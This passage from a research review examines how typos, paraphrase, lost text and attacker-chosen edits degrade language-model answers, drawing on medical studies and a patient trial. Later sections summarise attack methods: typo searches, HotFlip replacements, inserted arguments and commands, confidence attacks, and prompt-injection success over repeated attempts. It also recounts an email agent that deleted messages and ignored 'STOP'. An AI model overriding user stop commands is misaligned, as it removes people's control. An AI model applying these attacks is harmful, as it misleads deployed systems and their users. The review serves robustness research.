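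The effect of typos also varied by language. With typos in 10% of words, the Gemma models lost 11.9% of their score in Russian, 10.6% in Bengali, 9.7% in Arabic and 9.4% in Hindi. They lost only 1.5% in German and scored slightly higher in English than they had without typos. The Qwen models lost 17.5% in Bengali. Most published typo tests use English, so they probably understate the problem for companies whose customers write in other languages.

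Larger models were not always more robust. The relative loss fell from 9.9% in the smallest Gemma to 3.7% in the largest, but the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%. None of these models is near the current frontier, and MulTypo does not simulate phone keyboards or autocorrect, which can replace a misspelled word with a different, correctly spelled one.

### Reasoning and newer models

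Working through a problem before answering could help a model recover the intended word from a misspelling. Romanou and colleagues tested this by prompting Claude Opus 4.5 to write out its reasoning. Word-level changes then lowered its score by 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 when it answered directly. These figures exclude questions whose answers the software could not read, so they can't be compared with the losses in the main table. The changes also lowered GPT-5's rating of the written reasoning by a little over two points out of 100.

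In a later experiment, by contrast, typos lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 more with reasoning on than with it off. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, put a keyboard typo into 10% of the words in four benchmarks. With reasoning off, the model's score fell by 9.3 points, from 90.8% to 81.5%. With reasoning set to high, it fell by 14.7 points from almost the same starting score. Swapping adjacent letters did less damage, but the score again fell further with reasoning on. Reasoning did not make either model immune to noise, and whether it helps is still an open question, because the GPT-5.4 tests used samples of only 100 questions and the two studies differ in their models, tasks and types of noise.

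Zhu and colleagues also looked for the cause, using open models whose internals they could inspect. A typo splits a familiar word into several unusual tokens. Fillers such as "um" also lengthen the prompt but leave its words intact, and they lowered Qwen3.5-9B's GSM8K score by only half a point. Keyboard typos lowered it by 14 points and swapped letters by 28, so the extra length does not explain the harm.

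They found that the broken pieces also draw a disproportionate share of the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each part of the text influences the rest. In an experiment on 100 maths problems with Llama 3.1 8B, typos lowered the score by 34 points. Restoring the attention pattern from the clean prompt, while leaving the damaged words in place, made the score worse. Restoring the internal representations of the correct words recovered 56% of the loss, and restoring both recovered 71%. Two other models also did best with both repairs, and the result for the fourth was too uncertain to interpret.

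Accuracy fell sharply as typos became more frequent. The four open models in the main test averaged 68.6% on GSM8K with no typos, 61.9% with keyboard typos in 5% of words, 55.7% at 10% and 19.1% at 30%. One typo in 20 words, a rate easy to imagine in a real message, lowered these small models' accuracy by nearly seven points.

There are two reasons to treat the exact figures with caution. First, Llama 3.1 8B lost 18 points to keyboard typos in the main test but 5 in a follow-up on the same benchmark with the same share of altered words. Swapped letters lowered its score by 28 points in the main test and 1 in the follow-up. Second, Zhu and colleagues also found that damaged numbers dominated the failures on maths problems, and a typo in a number may change the problem's meaning. MulTypo skips numbers, which may be part of the reason its errors lower maths scores less.

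A limited search found no controlled test of typos, layout or paraphrase on GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or comparable models. These changes may well hurt their performance less, since the strongest models generally lose less than the weakest. But the GPT-5.4 result suggests that more reasoning may not remove the problem.

### Paraphrase and changes of meaning

Studies seem to disagree about how much paraphrase lowers benchmark scores. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models in *Same Meaning, Different Scores* and found that replacing words with synonyms lowered MMLU scores by an average of 7.7 points, while rearranging the grammar lowered them by 1.6. Llama 3.3 70B lost 9.3 points to synonyms. In Brittlebench, the same model lost an average of 0.8 points to word-for-word paraphrase across six benchmarks, including MMLU.

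The explanation probably lies in what each team rewrote. Kostić and colleagues had a language model replace words in the answer options as well as the question. One example question is about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, whose theory is called the "hierarchy of needs". In the rewritten version, the correct option is "Ladder of necessities". A student who knew the theory might still work it out, but the question no longer contains the term it was testing. Kostić and colleagues told the model to keep specialist terms, but they report no human check that it did.

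Their other results fit this explanation. In SQuAD, a test in which the model has to find the answer in a passage, they protected the answer from rewriting, and the gap between the two kinds of change almost disappeared. Synonyms lowered scores by 3.4 points and grammar changes by 2.7. They also report that synonyms lowered the MMLU scores of larger models more. Replacing the term "hierarchy of needs" does not hurt a model that never learned it, and the smallest models in the study already scored no better than chance.

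Brittlebench may err in the opposite direction. Romanou and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's paraphrases could make a question easier by putting it into standard language, whereas customers reword things less tidily. Llama 3.1 8B scored up to 3.2 points higher on the paraphrases. Still, rewording that keeps the meaning seems to lower the scores of most of these models by only about a point or less on average, though GPT-5 in its minimal mode is an exception.

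Paraphrasing can change individual answers while barely changing the average score. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% on a set of factual questions and 37.4% after paraphrasing, but the mismatch rate between the two sets of answers was 13.9%. Some questions went from right to wrong, and almost as many went from wrong to right. The number of failures stays nearly the same, but whether a particular customer gets a wrong answer depends partly on how they phrased the question.

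### Whether the scoring creates the sensitivity

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from crude scoring. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, each with 12 templates that varied the instructions, the option labels and the requested answer format. They scored the results in two ways. The traditional method for multiple-choice questions selects the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, without having the model write an answer. In the alternative method, the model replied freely and another language model judged whether the reply matched the correct answer.

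Under the traditional scoring method, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Using a judge reduced the standard deviation to half a point. It also raised the average rank correlation between templates, calculated over four open models, from 0.30 to 0.92. The two methods gave almost the same result on a maths benchmark whose scoring program recognises equivalent expressions, so such a program can score answers as well as a judge.

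This objection applies to Sclar and colleagues' 76-point gap, because their main results also came from ranking the probabilities of the options. They found even larger gaps with a second method, which checked whether the model's written reply began with the expected answer. But that method is also strict, and would mark "The answer is B" wrong if the expected text was "B".

In Hua and colleagues' own data, some sensitivity remains after the scoring is fixed. For each benchmark, three students graded 600 answers, covering 50 questions in all 12 templates. The verdict was the same for every template on 73% of the questions, but on only 52% for GPQA, the hardest science test. On the remaining questions, the answer was right in some templates and wrong in others. These differences largely cancelled out, so the averages were stable.

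Using a model as a judge creates further problems. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines whether a judge gives the same score when its instructions are reworded. In Hua and colleagues' test on ARC, replacing the judge with a model from another company hardly changed the results, but matching a reply to one of four options is about the easiest task a judge can have.

In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) measured how often software could read models' answers. Mehta asked four open models the same questions with five different instructions for formatting the reply. One was to return only JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. Microsoft's Phi-4 put a formatting mark in front of the JSON in 85% of its replies. The scoring program could read only 2.8% of its answers and marked 0.7% correct. Phi-4's accuracy differed by 76 points on average between its best and worst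 instructions, compared with 2.4 points for the much larger Qwen 2.5 72B. Most of the differences came from whether the program could read the answers. Mehta also cut off every reply after 24 tokens, which probably lowered accuracy when the model was asked to reason before answering.

Brittlebench has a similar weakness. Its software looks for the answer between two markers that the model has to write, and wrong answers alone don't easily explain some of its lowest scores. Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7% on the multiple-choice tests when the prompt included worked examples and was enclosed in quotation marks. Most of the questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. Most likely, many of the model's replies lacked the markers. The large drops in small models' scores when padding is added are therefore poor evidence that padding makes a model misunderstand a question.

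The typo results are harder to attribute to missed answer formats. Zhao and colleagues put errors only in the questions and left the instructions clean, so the model received the same request for a specific answer format each time. Hua and colleagues did not test misspelled questions. Typos could still make a model drop the required format, but these studies give no evidence that this accounts for most of the loss.

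Whether an unparseable answer is a real failure depends on who or what receives it. A stray formatting mark does no harm when the shop's assistant writes to a customer, but it can stop the refund when the reply goes to a payment program that accepts only JSON, even if the model interpreted the request correctly.

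## Missing text and real users: studies from medicine

Benchmark questions usually contain every fact needed to answer them, but patients who write to a medical chatbot may leave out the most important symptom. They must also understand the reply and act on it. Medical researchers have studied these problems by altering medical text and patient messages, and by having members of the public use chatbots.

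### Typos, homophones and removed words

Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, altered the text in three tasks: judging the mood of a tweet, sorting medical abstracts by type of disease, and answering a question about a patient's medical note. They misspelled or removed words at levels of 10%, 30% and 50%, and swapped words for homophones (such as "decease" for "disease") at levels of 10%, 20% and 30%. They tested a GPT model and a Llama model on all three tasks, and BlueBERT, a version of BERT for medical text, on the first two.

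The table sorts the results by how much the score changed relative to the original text. Each row covers 24 combinations of model, task and level.

| Change to the text | Score rose | Fell by less than 5% | Fell by 5% to 50% | Fell by more than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Homophones | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Removed words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Removing words did more harm than any other change. The differences were statistically significant but small by the usual conventions, with an effect size of about 0.13. Typos and homophones did about equal harm.

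Joshi and colleagues call the models notably robust because scores rose or held steady in 151 of 270 cases. Each case is the result for one of 72 experimental combinations on one scoring measure, so the same combination is counted several times. The 15 largest falls all came from the tweets and abstracts, so none came from the question-answering task, which is the closest to what a patient might ask.

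Some of the gains look accidental. The dataset labelled one abstract about gallbladder cancer as digestive disease, so the model's answer of "neoplasm", meaning a tumour, counted as wrong. When Joshi and colleagues damaged words such as "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model switched to the expected label.

### Why a gap differs from a typo

A reader can tell which word the misspelling "diabtes" stands for, but has to guess a missing word from the surrounding text. One of Joshi and colleagues' altered questions includes the phrase "the patient's scleral ___ and overall quality of ___". Most readers can supply "life", and a doctor could supply "icterus", a yellowing of the eyes. Nobody can reliably fill the gap in "I take 20 mg of ___ every morning".

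Suppose 100 patients write "I've had a bad headache since this morning" and don't mention how it started. For ten of them it came on suddenly and they need emergency care, while the other 90 can safely stay at home. A model that has to answer from those words alone can be right for at most 90 patients, by telling all 100 to stay at home. Sending everyone to hospital would protect the ten but be wrong for the rest. If the model asks how the headache started, it could be right for all 100. More medical knowledge would not raise the limit of 90, because the messages are identical.

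A test that demands an immediate answer gives a model no credit for asking for missing information. Joshi and colleagues scored the question-answering task by how closely the wording matched a reference answer, so a sensible request for the missing word would have scored badly. *Beyond MedQA* (2025) similarly criticizes medical question sets for often supplying the history and test results that a doctor has to ask for at a first consultation.

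The harm also depends on which facts are missing. *How User Framing Affects Medical AI Reliability*, a trade-press summary of tests on medical questions, reports that accuracy fell most without physical examination findings or test results, and that missing demographic details generally mattered less. Patients at home seldom have examination findings or test results. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) lists Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash as more affected by a missing medical history.

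Models outside medicine also tend to answer before they have enough information. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested models with simulated users who gave their instructions a piece at a time. Across 15 models and six tasks, performance was 39% lower on average than when the models received complete instructions at once. The models often made assumptions about missing details, produced a full answer too early and still relied on it after more information arrived.

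*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the loss mainly to a mismatch between what users write and what models take them to mean. A step that rewrote users' messages to match their real goals recovered much of the lost performance. The paper also notes that the simulated users never corrected a model's wrong assumptions, which some real users would do.

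### Text lost at the context limit

Software can also remove text that the user did send. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when the input exceeds this limit, many services drop text from the beginning or middle without reporting an error. The model may then lose the operator's instructions.

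The large providers' documentation describes more varied behavior. OpenAI's developer interface rejects overlong input with an error by default, but developers can choose an automatic setting that drops the oldest items instead. In the forum thread *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a developer reported that this setting cut anything over about 75,000 tokens, far below the models' stated limits. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the company's newer models stop with an explicit signal when they reach the limit, which is a million tokens for Claude Fable 5. Chat interfaces, however, may discard the oldest text as new text arrives. Cohere's *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?* describes an automatic setting that drops the documents it ranks as least relevant.

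Users can more easily lose text unknowingly with Ollama, a program that runs models on their own computers. Ollama's *Context length* lists a default context of about 4,000 tokens on machines with less than 24 GiB of graphics memory, which a few long documents would fill. Once the context is full, the program removes the oldest messages without an error or a warning in its normal logs, according to FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*.

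Agents often use compaction, which replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary. In February 2026, Willison quoted an account by Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, who had given an agent called OpenClaw access to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. By her account, the agent lost the instruction during compaction and started deleting emails, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

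Compaction may not fully explain the failure. Yue's screenshot shows the agent continuing after she had typed "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW", and the loss of an earlier instruction doesn't explain why those messages had no effect. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she told other users she had deleted the "be proactive" instructions she could find beforehand, but might have missed something. The case belongs with natural noise because nobody was trying to make the agent fail, even though her original instruction was clear and complete.

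### Typos, spacing and tone in patient messages

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) kept the medical facts and changed how patients expressed them. They made nine altered versions of each of 61 cancer cases, which included a question from the patient, and 147 health questions from Reddit. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered each version at least three times. The researchers then used the smaller Llama model to label whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, visit a clinician, or get a test or other medical resource.

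A model may give different advice when it receives the same message twice. Gourabathina and colleagues measured how often this happened with the original messages and compared that rate with the rate for altered messages. This let them separate the effect of the alterations from ordinary randomness, which Brittlebench could not do with single runs.

The table shows the results for advice on managing at home, in percentage points above the rate for repeated runs of the original message.

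| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to managing at home | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Extra white space | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

The last column covers only cases with a clinician's answer, so it can exceed the column before it. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported that all nine changes increased suggestions to manage at home by 7 to 9 percent, but that range describes advice that changed in either direction. For typos, the extra shift towards home was only one point, with a margin of error of ±2.6 points. The evidence that typos keep patients away from care is therefore weak, although wrong advice to stay at home did rise slightly.

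White space and lower case are clearer evidence, because they leave every word intact and still moved advice towards managing at home. Uncertain language is harder to interpret. Adding "maybe" or "sort of" to a description of chest pain could reasonably change how sure a doctor is that the patient has chest pain, so it may not preserve the meaning.

Overall accuracy on these two sets of messages did not change, so an average score would not have shown the increase in wrong advice to stay at home. Such advice can do more harm than an unnecessary appointment.

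The errors also differed by gender. Gourabathina and colleagues had removed conditions that affect only one sex, so the patient's gender should not have mattered. Under most of the changes, the models more often stopped recommending a visit for women than for men, including for women who needed one. Advice on managing at home often varied more for men, but the models wrongly told more women to manage at home. With extra white space, they made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. Similar gaps appeared when the researchers removed the gender markers and grouped patients by the gender each model guessed.

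A separate test of diagnosis used 1,333 cases, drawn mostly from medical exam questions. Typos lowered accuracy by 6.5% in simulated doctor-patient conversations and by 7.0% when the model received the same cases as plain descriptions. Conversation therefore seems to have added nothing to the loss, although Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that it amplifies the problem.

Doctors might also react to a patient's tone. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) asked 36 medical students to make the same kinds of decision. The students' decisions changed less than the models' in response to changes of tone or gender, but more in response to case summaries written by a model. The comparison did not include typos.

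### A trial with members of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions behind their choice. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions for each scenario.

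Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a Cohere model that searches the internet before answering) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service site. Each group completed 600 scenarios. Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

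| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model named one when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one at the end | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases on average, while participants using them did so in fewer than 44.2%. Control participants, who relied on their usual methods, chose correctly about as often as those using the models and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

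Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could suggest.

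In a scenario based on a bleed around the brain, two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and the model told that person to seek emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. The missing detail probably contributed, but it doesn't excuse the advice to lie down, because the symptoms both people described can also mean meningitis.

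Participants also missed correct suggestions from the models. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant, and participants had to choose among them. The participants' final lists were hardly better, with 38.7% of the conditions relevant. In one conversation, the model recommended calling both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

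On average, the share of cases in which a relevant condition was named fell by about 26 percentage points between the model working alone and the model in conversation, and by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer. A misspelled message can affect which conditions the model mentions, but it can't easily explain why someone ignores a correct suggestion. Typos therefore probably account for no more than the first drop, and missing symptoms and narrow questions also contributed to it. The trial doesn't establish a minimum effect, so typos could have contributed almost nothing.

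Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants, and did poorly on different scenarios than people did. This is a reason for caution about the simulated conversations in *The Medium is the Message* and *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*.

The trial also has limits, because participants acted out a written scenario without the pain or fear of a real illness, and the models date from 2024. Newer models would probably score higher when tested alone, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether people using them would also do better.

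### Separating the causes

Joshi et al. and Gourabathina et al. changed one thing at a time, so they can attribute a difference in output to a typo, a gap or a change of tone. But like benchmark scores, their results don't show how often a deployed system would fail. The trial measured the total loss between a capable model and its user's decision, but its design can't show how much of that loss came from spelling, missing facts or misread answers.

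A further experiment could combine the two approaches. Bean and colleagues have published their data, so researchers could correct only the spelling in the participants' messages, rerun the models and count how often they mention a relevant condition. Adding the missing symptoms in a separate run would measure how much incomplete descriptions lower that count. The comparison would be cleanest for opening messages, because later messages depend on the model's earlier replies.

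## Experiments that compare random edits with an attacker's edits

The medical researchers altered messages without looking for the most harmful version, which an attacker would look for. Measuring how much more harm that search causes requires testing random and selected edits on the same model and questions.

### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose one tester puts a single random typo into each customer message, and an assistant's error rate rises by one percentage point. A second tester lets a program choose up to ten typos per message, and the error rate rises by 40 points. The program may have chosen more damaging typos, but it could also make up to ten times as many. To separate the two effects, the second tester needs a random control with the same number and kind of edits.

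Testers also have to count queries, the number of times an attack program runs the model to try out a candidate edit. A customer sends one message, while an attack program may try a thousand candidates and report the worst result. *PivotAttack* (2026) limits every attack it compares to 100 queries and reports how much of the text each one changed.

Searches also tend to find edits that change the correct answer, because the model's reply then disagrees with the answer key even if the model is right. In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked Jev, a model that returns a choice, a probability or a rating instead of text, so that other software can act on it directly. One attack added options that were meant to be wrong but closely resembled the right one, and it appeared to succeed on 38.4% of questions. Many of the added options were also correct, and after a review removed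 the invalid questions, the success rate was 8.3%.

### The same number of typos, random or selected

Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, limited their attack to typing mistakes people make: hitting a neighbouring key, doubling a letter, leaving one out or adding a space. Their program looked for influential words in a question, tried typos in them, kept the most damaging one, and then repeated the search for the next edit.

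They used Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to search for damaging typos, and then gave the same misspelled questions to larger models. The table shows percentage accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems.

| Model | No edits | 1 edit | 2 edits | 4 edits | 8 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 43.7 | 38.6 | 35.4 | 27.1 | 19.2 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 68.5 | 66.7 | 62.8 | 57.9 | 53.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72 | 68 | 66 | 62 | 58 |
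| GPT-4 | 88 | 87 | 86 | 84 | 81 |

With four random typos, Mistral-7B scored 39.2%. One selected typo therefore lowered its score about as much as four random ones, and four selected typos lowered it nearly four times as much.

Gan and colleagues ran the same control on two other models and two other benchmarks, MMLU and a set of reasoning puzzles called BBH. The next table shows the average points lost across the three benchmarks with four typos per question.

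| Model | Random typos | Selected typos | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.6 | 11.9 | 9.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.3 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.6 | 9.7 | 9.1 |

The paper reports that selected typos lowered Gemma-7B's score by 6.3 points, but the loss calculated from its scores is 8.3. Selected typos lowered every model's score by eight or nine points more than random typos did. A ratio of the two losses would be misleading, because random typos harmed Gemma and Vicuna so little that a small change in those losses would greatly change the ratio.

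The typos used on Vicuna came from the search on Mistral-7B, so the Vicuna result also shows that an attacker doesn't always need access to the target model. GPT-4 was less affected, losing four points on GSM8K with four edits and seven points with eight. Gan and colleagues conclude that typos have a negligible effect on models that understand text about as well as people do.

The evidence does not support so strong a claim. They did not search for typos that would lower GPT-4's own scores, and they tested it on only 100 questions per benchmark. They also report no random control for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so it is unclear how much of those losses came from selecting the typos. Zhu and colleagues' random typos also lowered the score of the much newer GPT-5.4.

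Some of the selected typos may also have changed the questions. One example asks which quality an objective should not have, and the program turned the option "Time-bound" into "Tie-bound". Gan and colleagues measured the similarity between the original and edited questions by token overlap, which would not catch a change like this. Random typos can produce the same kind of error, but a search is more likely to keep it. The eight or nine points therefore probably come partly from questions that had become harder for people too.

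The program's usual edits suggest that most of the harm did not depend on such cases. Its most common edit was an extra space, which leaves every letter in place. Nearly half of the words it edited were nouns, which carry much of a question's content.

### Random positions, selected replacements

An attacker chooses both where to edit and what to put there. *How Perturbations Propagate* isolates the effect of the replacement. Its program picked token positions at random in 300 Wikipedia passages and used the gradient method HotFlip to find a damaging replacement for each. The control put a random token in every position that HotFlip had changed.

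The paper measures loss, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, had the following average losses.

| Share of tokens changed | Unchanged text | Random replacements | Selected replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.92 | 4.81 | 5.38 |
| 30% | 3.92 | 8.52 | 11.03 |

Selected replacements raised the loss by 64% more than random ones when the program changed 5% of the tokens, and by 55% more when it changed 30%. At the 5% rate, the loss was 0.53 to 0.65 higher with selected replacements than with random ones in all six models tested. Because the loss is a logarithm, the typical probability the models gave to a token was 41% to 48% lower with selected replacements.

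The effect on what the models wrote was smaller. With 5% of the tokens changed, GPT-2's continuation differed from the original by 25% of its length for selected replacements and 18% for random ones. With 30% changed, the figures were 64% and 57%. One reason the effect on the loss was larger may be that the loss covers the altered text itself, so a bizarre replacement raises it even if the model predicts the text that follows well. Neither the loss nor the change in the continuation measures how many questions a model would get wrong.

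Most of HotFlip's advantage over random replacement seems to have come from testing candidate replacements on the model rather than from the gradients alone. For each position, the attack used gradients to shortlist candidates and then ran the model on each one. At the 30% rate, the paper reports an average loss of 8.91 with one candidate per position, not far above the 8.52 for random replacements, although this weaker attack may have made fewer changes. With 100 candidates, the average loss was 11.65.

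Changing 30% of the tokens in a 128-token passage means changing 38 positions, and testing a shortlist of 50 candidates at each one takes 1,900 trial runs. An attacker can do this freely with a copy of an open model, but a company that runs a model on its own servers could notice 1,900 near-identical requests.

### How much a search adds when the attacker can add text

Attackers of deployed systems rarely have to limit themselves to typos. Hu and colleagues tested 12 kinds of attack on Jev, from changed letters to inserted arguments and commands. They counted an attack as successful only if Jev had answered correctly before the change and the change did not alter the correct answer.

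Hu and colleagues compared the first version of a question that the attack program proposed with the best version it found, for 465 pairs of a question and an attack method. The first version changed 13.1% of the correct decisions and the best one changed 43.2%. Attacks that finished within 24 queries already accounted for 29.0%. When they sent unchanged requests again, only 0.17% of the replies were wrong, so Jev's randomness explains almost none of the effect.

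The first version was already an attempt to cause an error, so the 13.1% is not a failure rate under natural noise. Attacks that changed only spelling or wording are the closest match to natural noise, and their first versions succeeded in 0.8% of cases. After a full search, edits of this kind succeeded on 13.4% of a larger set of questions. The experiment mainly limited queries, so the later versions may also contain more changes than the first ones.

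The table shows the success rates after a full search.

| Change to the request | Correct decisions changed |
|---|---|
| New order of answer options | 2.4% |
| Paraphrased sentence | 8.0% |
| Synonyms | 9.1% |
| Changed letters | 24.1% |
| Inserted argument for a wrong answer | 77.2% |
| Inserted command to give a wrong answer | 92.0% |

Successful attacks with changed letters needed a median of 578 queries, while successful arguments and commands typically needed 24. An attacker who can add sentences therefore gains far more by doing so than by searching for the most effective typo. Typo tests, even with selected typos, are also weak evidence of how a system would respond to an attacker who writes fluent prose.

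Hu and colleagues then gave the altered requests to eight open models without further search. The changed letters succeeded on 6.7% to 12.7% of those models' correct decisions, at most about half the rate on Jev. The inserted arguments succeeded on 55% to 96%, compared with 77.2% on Jev. Selected typos seem to depend on quirks of the model on which the attacker found them, while misleading arguments seem to work through a weakness that many models share. The weak effect on GPT-4 of typos found on Mistral fits this explanation, although the same typos transferred well to Vicuna.

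### Attacks on stated confidence

Some systems ask a model how sure it is and send doubtful cases to a person. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tried to lower the confidence that models state, such as "80%". They mainly tested Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, using general, medical and reasoning questions.

One of their attacks replaced words with synonyms, swapped neighbouring words or removed words at random until the model's stated confidence fell. Successful attacks took about nine tries on average. Confidence fell by an average of 7.6 points across all the questions. It did not drop on more than half of them, and it fell by an average of 17.6 points on the rest. The attack also changed 42% of the answers that had been correct. In general, someone who tries many random variations and keeps the ones that work is carrying out an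 attack, even if each variation looks like ordinary noise.

Attacks designed only to cause wrong answers lowered the models' stated confidence by at most 5%. But that test used a different dataset, so it doesn't show how much the choice of target matters.

In a second experiment, which had a better control, Obadinma and Zhu used a program to select a string of words that lowered the model's confidence when added to its standing instructions. They also selected a more natural-sounding version. The control was 20 random words from the same list of uncertainty-related terms. The table shows averages over three datasets and four ways of asking for confidence.

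| Added words | Llama 3 8B: fall in confidence | Llama 3 8B: correct answers changed | GPT-3.5: fall in confidence | GPT-3.5: correct answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.3 points | 45.2% | 0.8 points | 5.9% |
| Selected | 10.3 points | 55.9% | 1.6 points | 6.9% |
| Selected, natural-sounding | 3.4 points | 7.2% | 6.7 points | 6.5% |

The program searched for words that would lower the model's confidence. Random words had almost no effect on average confidence, so nearly all of the fall came from selection. Selection had much less effect on the answers. On Llama 3, random words changed almost as many correct answers as the selected words did, and far more than the natural-sounding ones did.

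These averages combine very different results, with the selected words lowering Llama 3's confidence by 29.5 points in one setting and by 0.2 in another. Outsiders usually can't edit a model's standing instructions, so the experiment represents a more powerful attacker than most companies face.

Obadinma and Zhu also removed words from a question one at a time, starting with the most important. Even with most of the question gone, average confidence stayed within 15% of its original level. This makes confidence hard to attack but also a poor warning of natural noise. Someone who pastes half a question may get a wrong answer with almost as much confidence as a right one.

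Jev's numerical confidence was no better protection when the search aimed at wrong answers. Hu and colleagues modelled a service that acts on an answer if Jev's confidence is at least 0.8 and otherwise asks a person. They used questions that Jev had answered correctly and confidently before the attack. After the attack, 41.3% of the answers fell below the threshold, so the service would have sent many more requests to staff. Of the answers that still passed, 23.5% were wrong, so the service would have acted wrongly on 13.8% of all the attacked requests.

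### Refusals and other safety behaviour

Safety tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, so a typo can make the outcome better or worse. In *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) tested several open models on harmful requests altered with realistic typos and paraphrases. The changes turned some refusals into unsafe answers and some unsafe answers into refusals.

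Changes in both directions can cancel out in an average, as they did with paraphrased benchmark questions. Suppose a model answers ten of 100 forbidden requests. With a typo added to each request, it refuses five of those ten but answers five that it had refused. The answer rate is still 10%, but an attacker who tries both versions of every request gets answers to 15 of them.

Some of these changes would happen without any typo, as Chouldechova and colleagues found when they repeated requests. A study of typos and refusals therefore needs to run the original request several times, as Gourabathina and colleagues did in their medical experiment.

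In a five-day project in mid-2026, a team on an AI safety training course tested how rewording prompts affects three other behaviours: honesty, attempts to persuade people, and sycophancy (a tendency to tell users what they want to hear). They included such repeats and gave 14 models 26 variations of each prompt, from typos to changes of tone. They found no consistent relationship between the type of change and the size of its effect, or between a model's general ability and its sensitivity to rewording.

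The main exception was that presenting a situation as hypothetical made models more sycophantic, particularly the weaker ones. Rewording the sycophancy prompts also changed nearly every model's score more than repeating the same prompt did. These results suggest that wording can alter the result of a safety test, but the project had only two or three original prompts per test and ran each variation four times, which is far too little data to estimate how often this happens.

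### Prompt injection after one attempt and after many

Tests of prompt injection usually compare one attempt with many. AI companies publish some of these results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. The following figures for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat.

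| Model and test | First attempt | After more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, test by the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding task | 0% | 0% after 200 |

In the first test, the success rate after 100 attempts was about 13 times the rate after one. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have been 38% after ten attempts and over 99% after 100. The slower rise suggests that some targets were much harder to attack than others, as Schaeffer and colleagues found with jailbreaks. Added safeguards lowered the success rate after 200 attempts on the graphical interface from 78.6% to 57.1%.

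The two Opus 4.6 tests gave different results. Even two hundred attempts failed in the coding task, so persistence helps only if the system has a weakness that the attacker can reach. A company that gives an agent access to a full graphical interface therefore can't rely on results from a restricted coding task.

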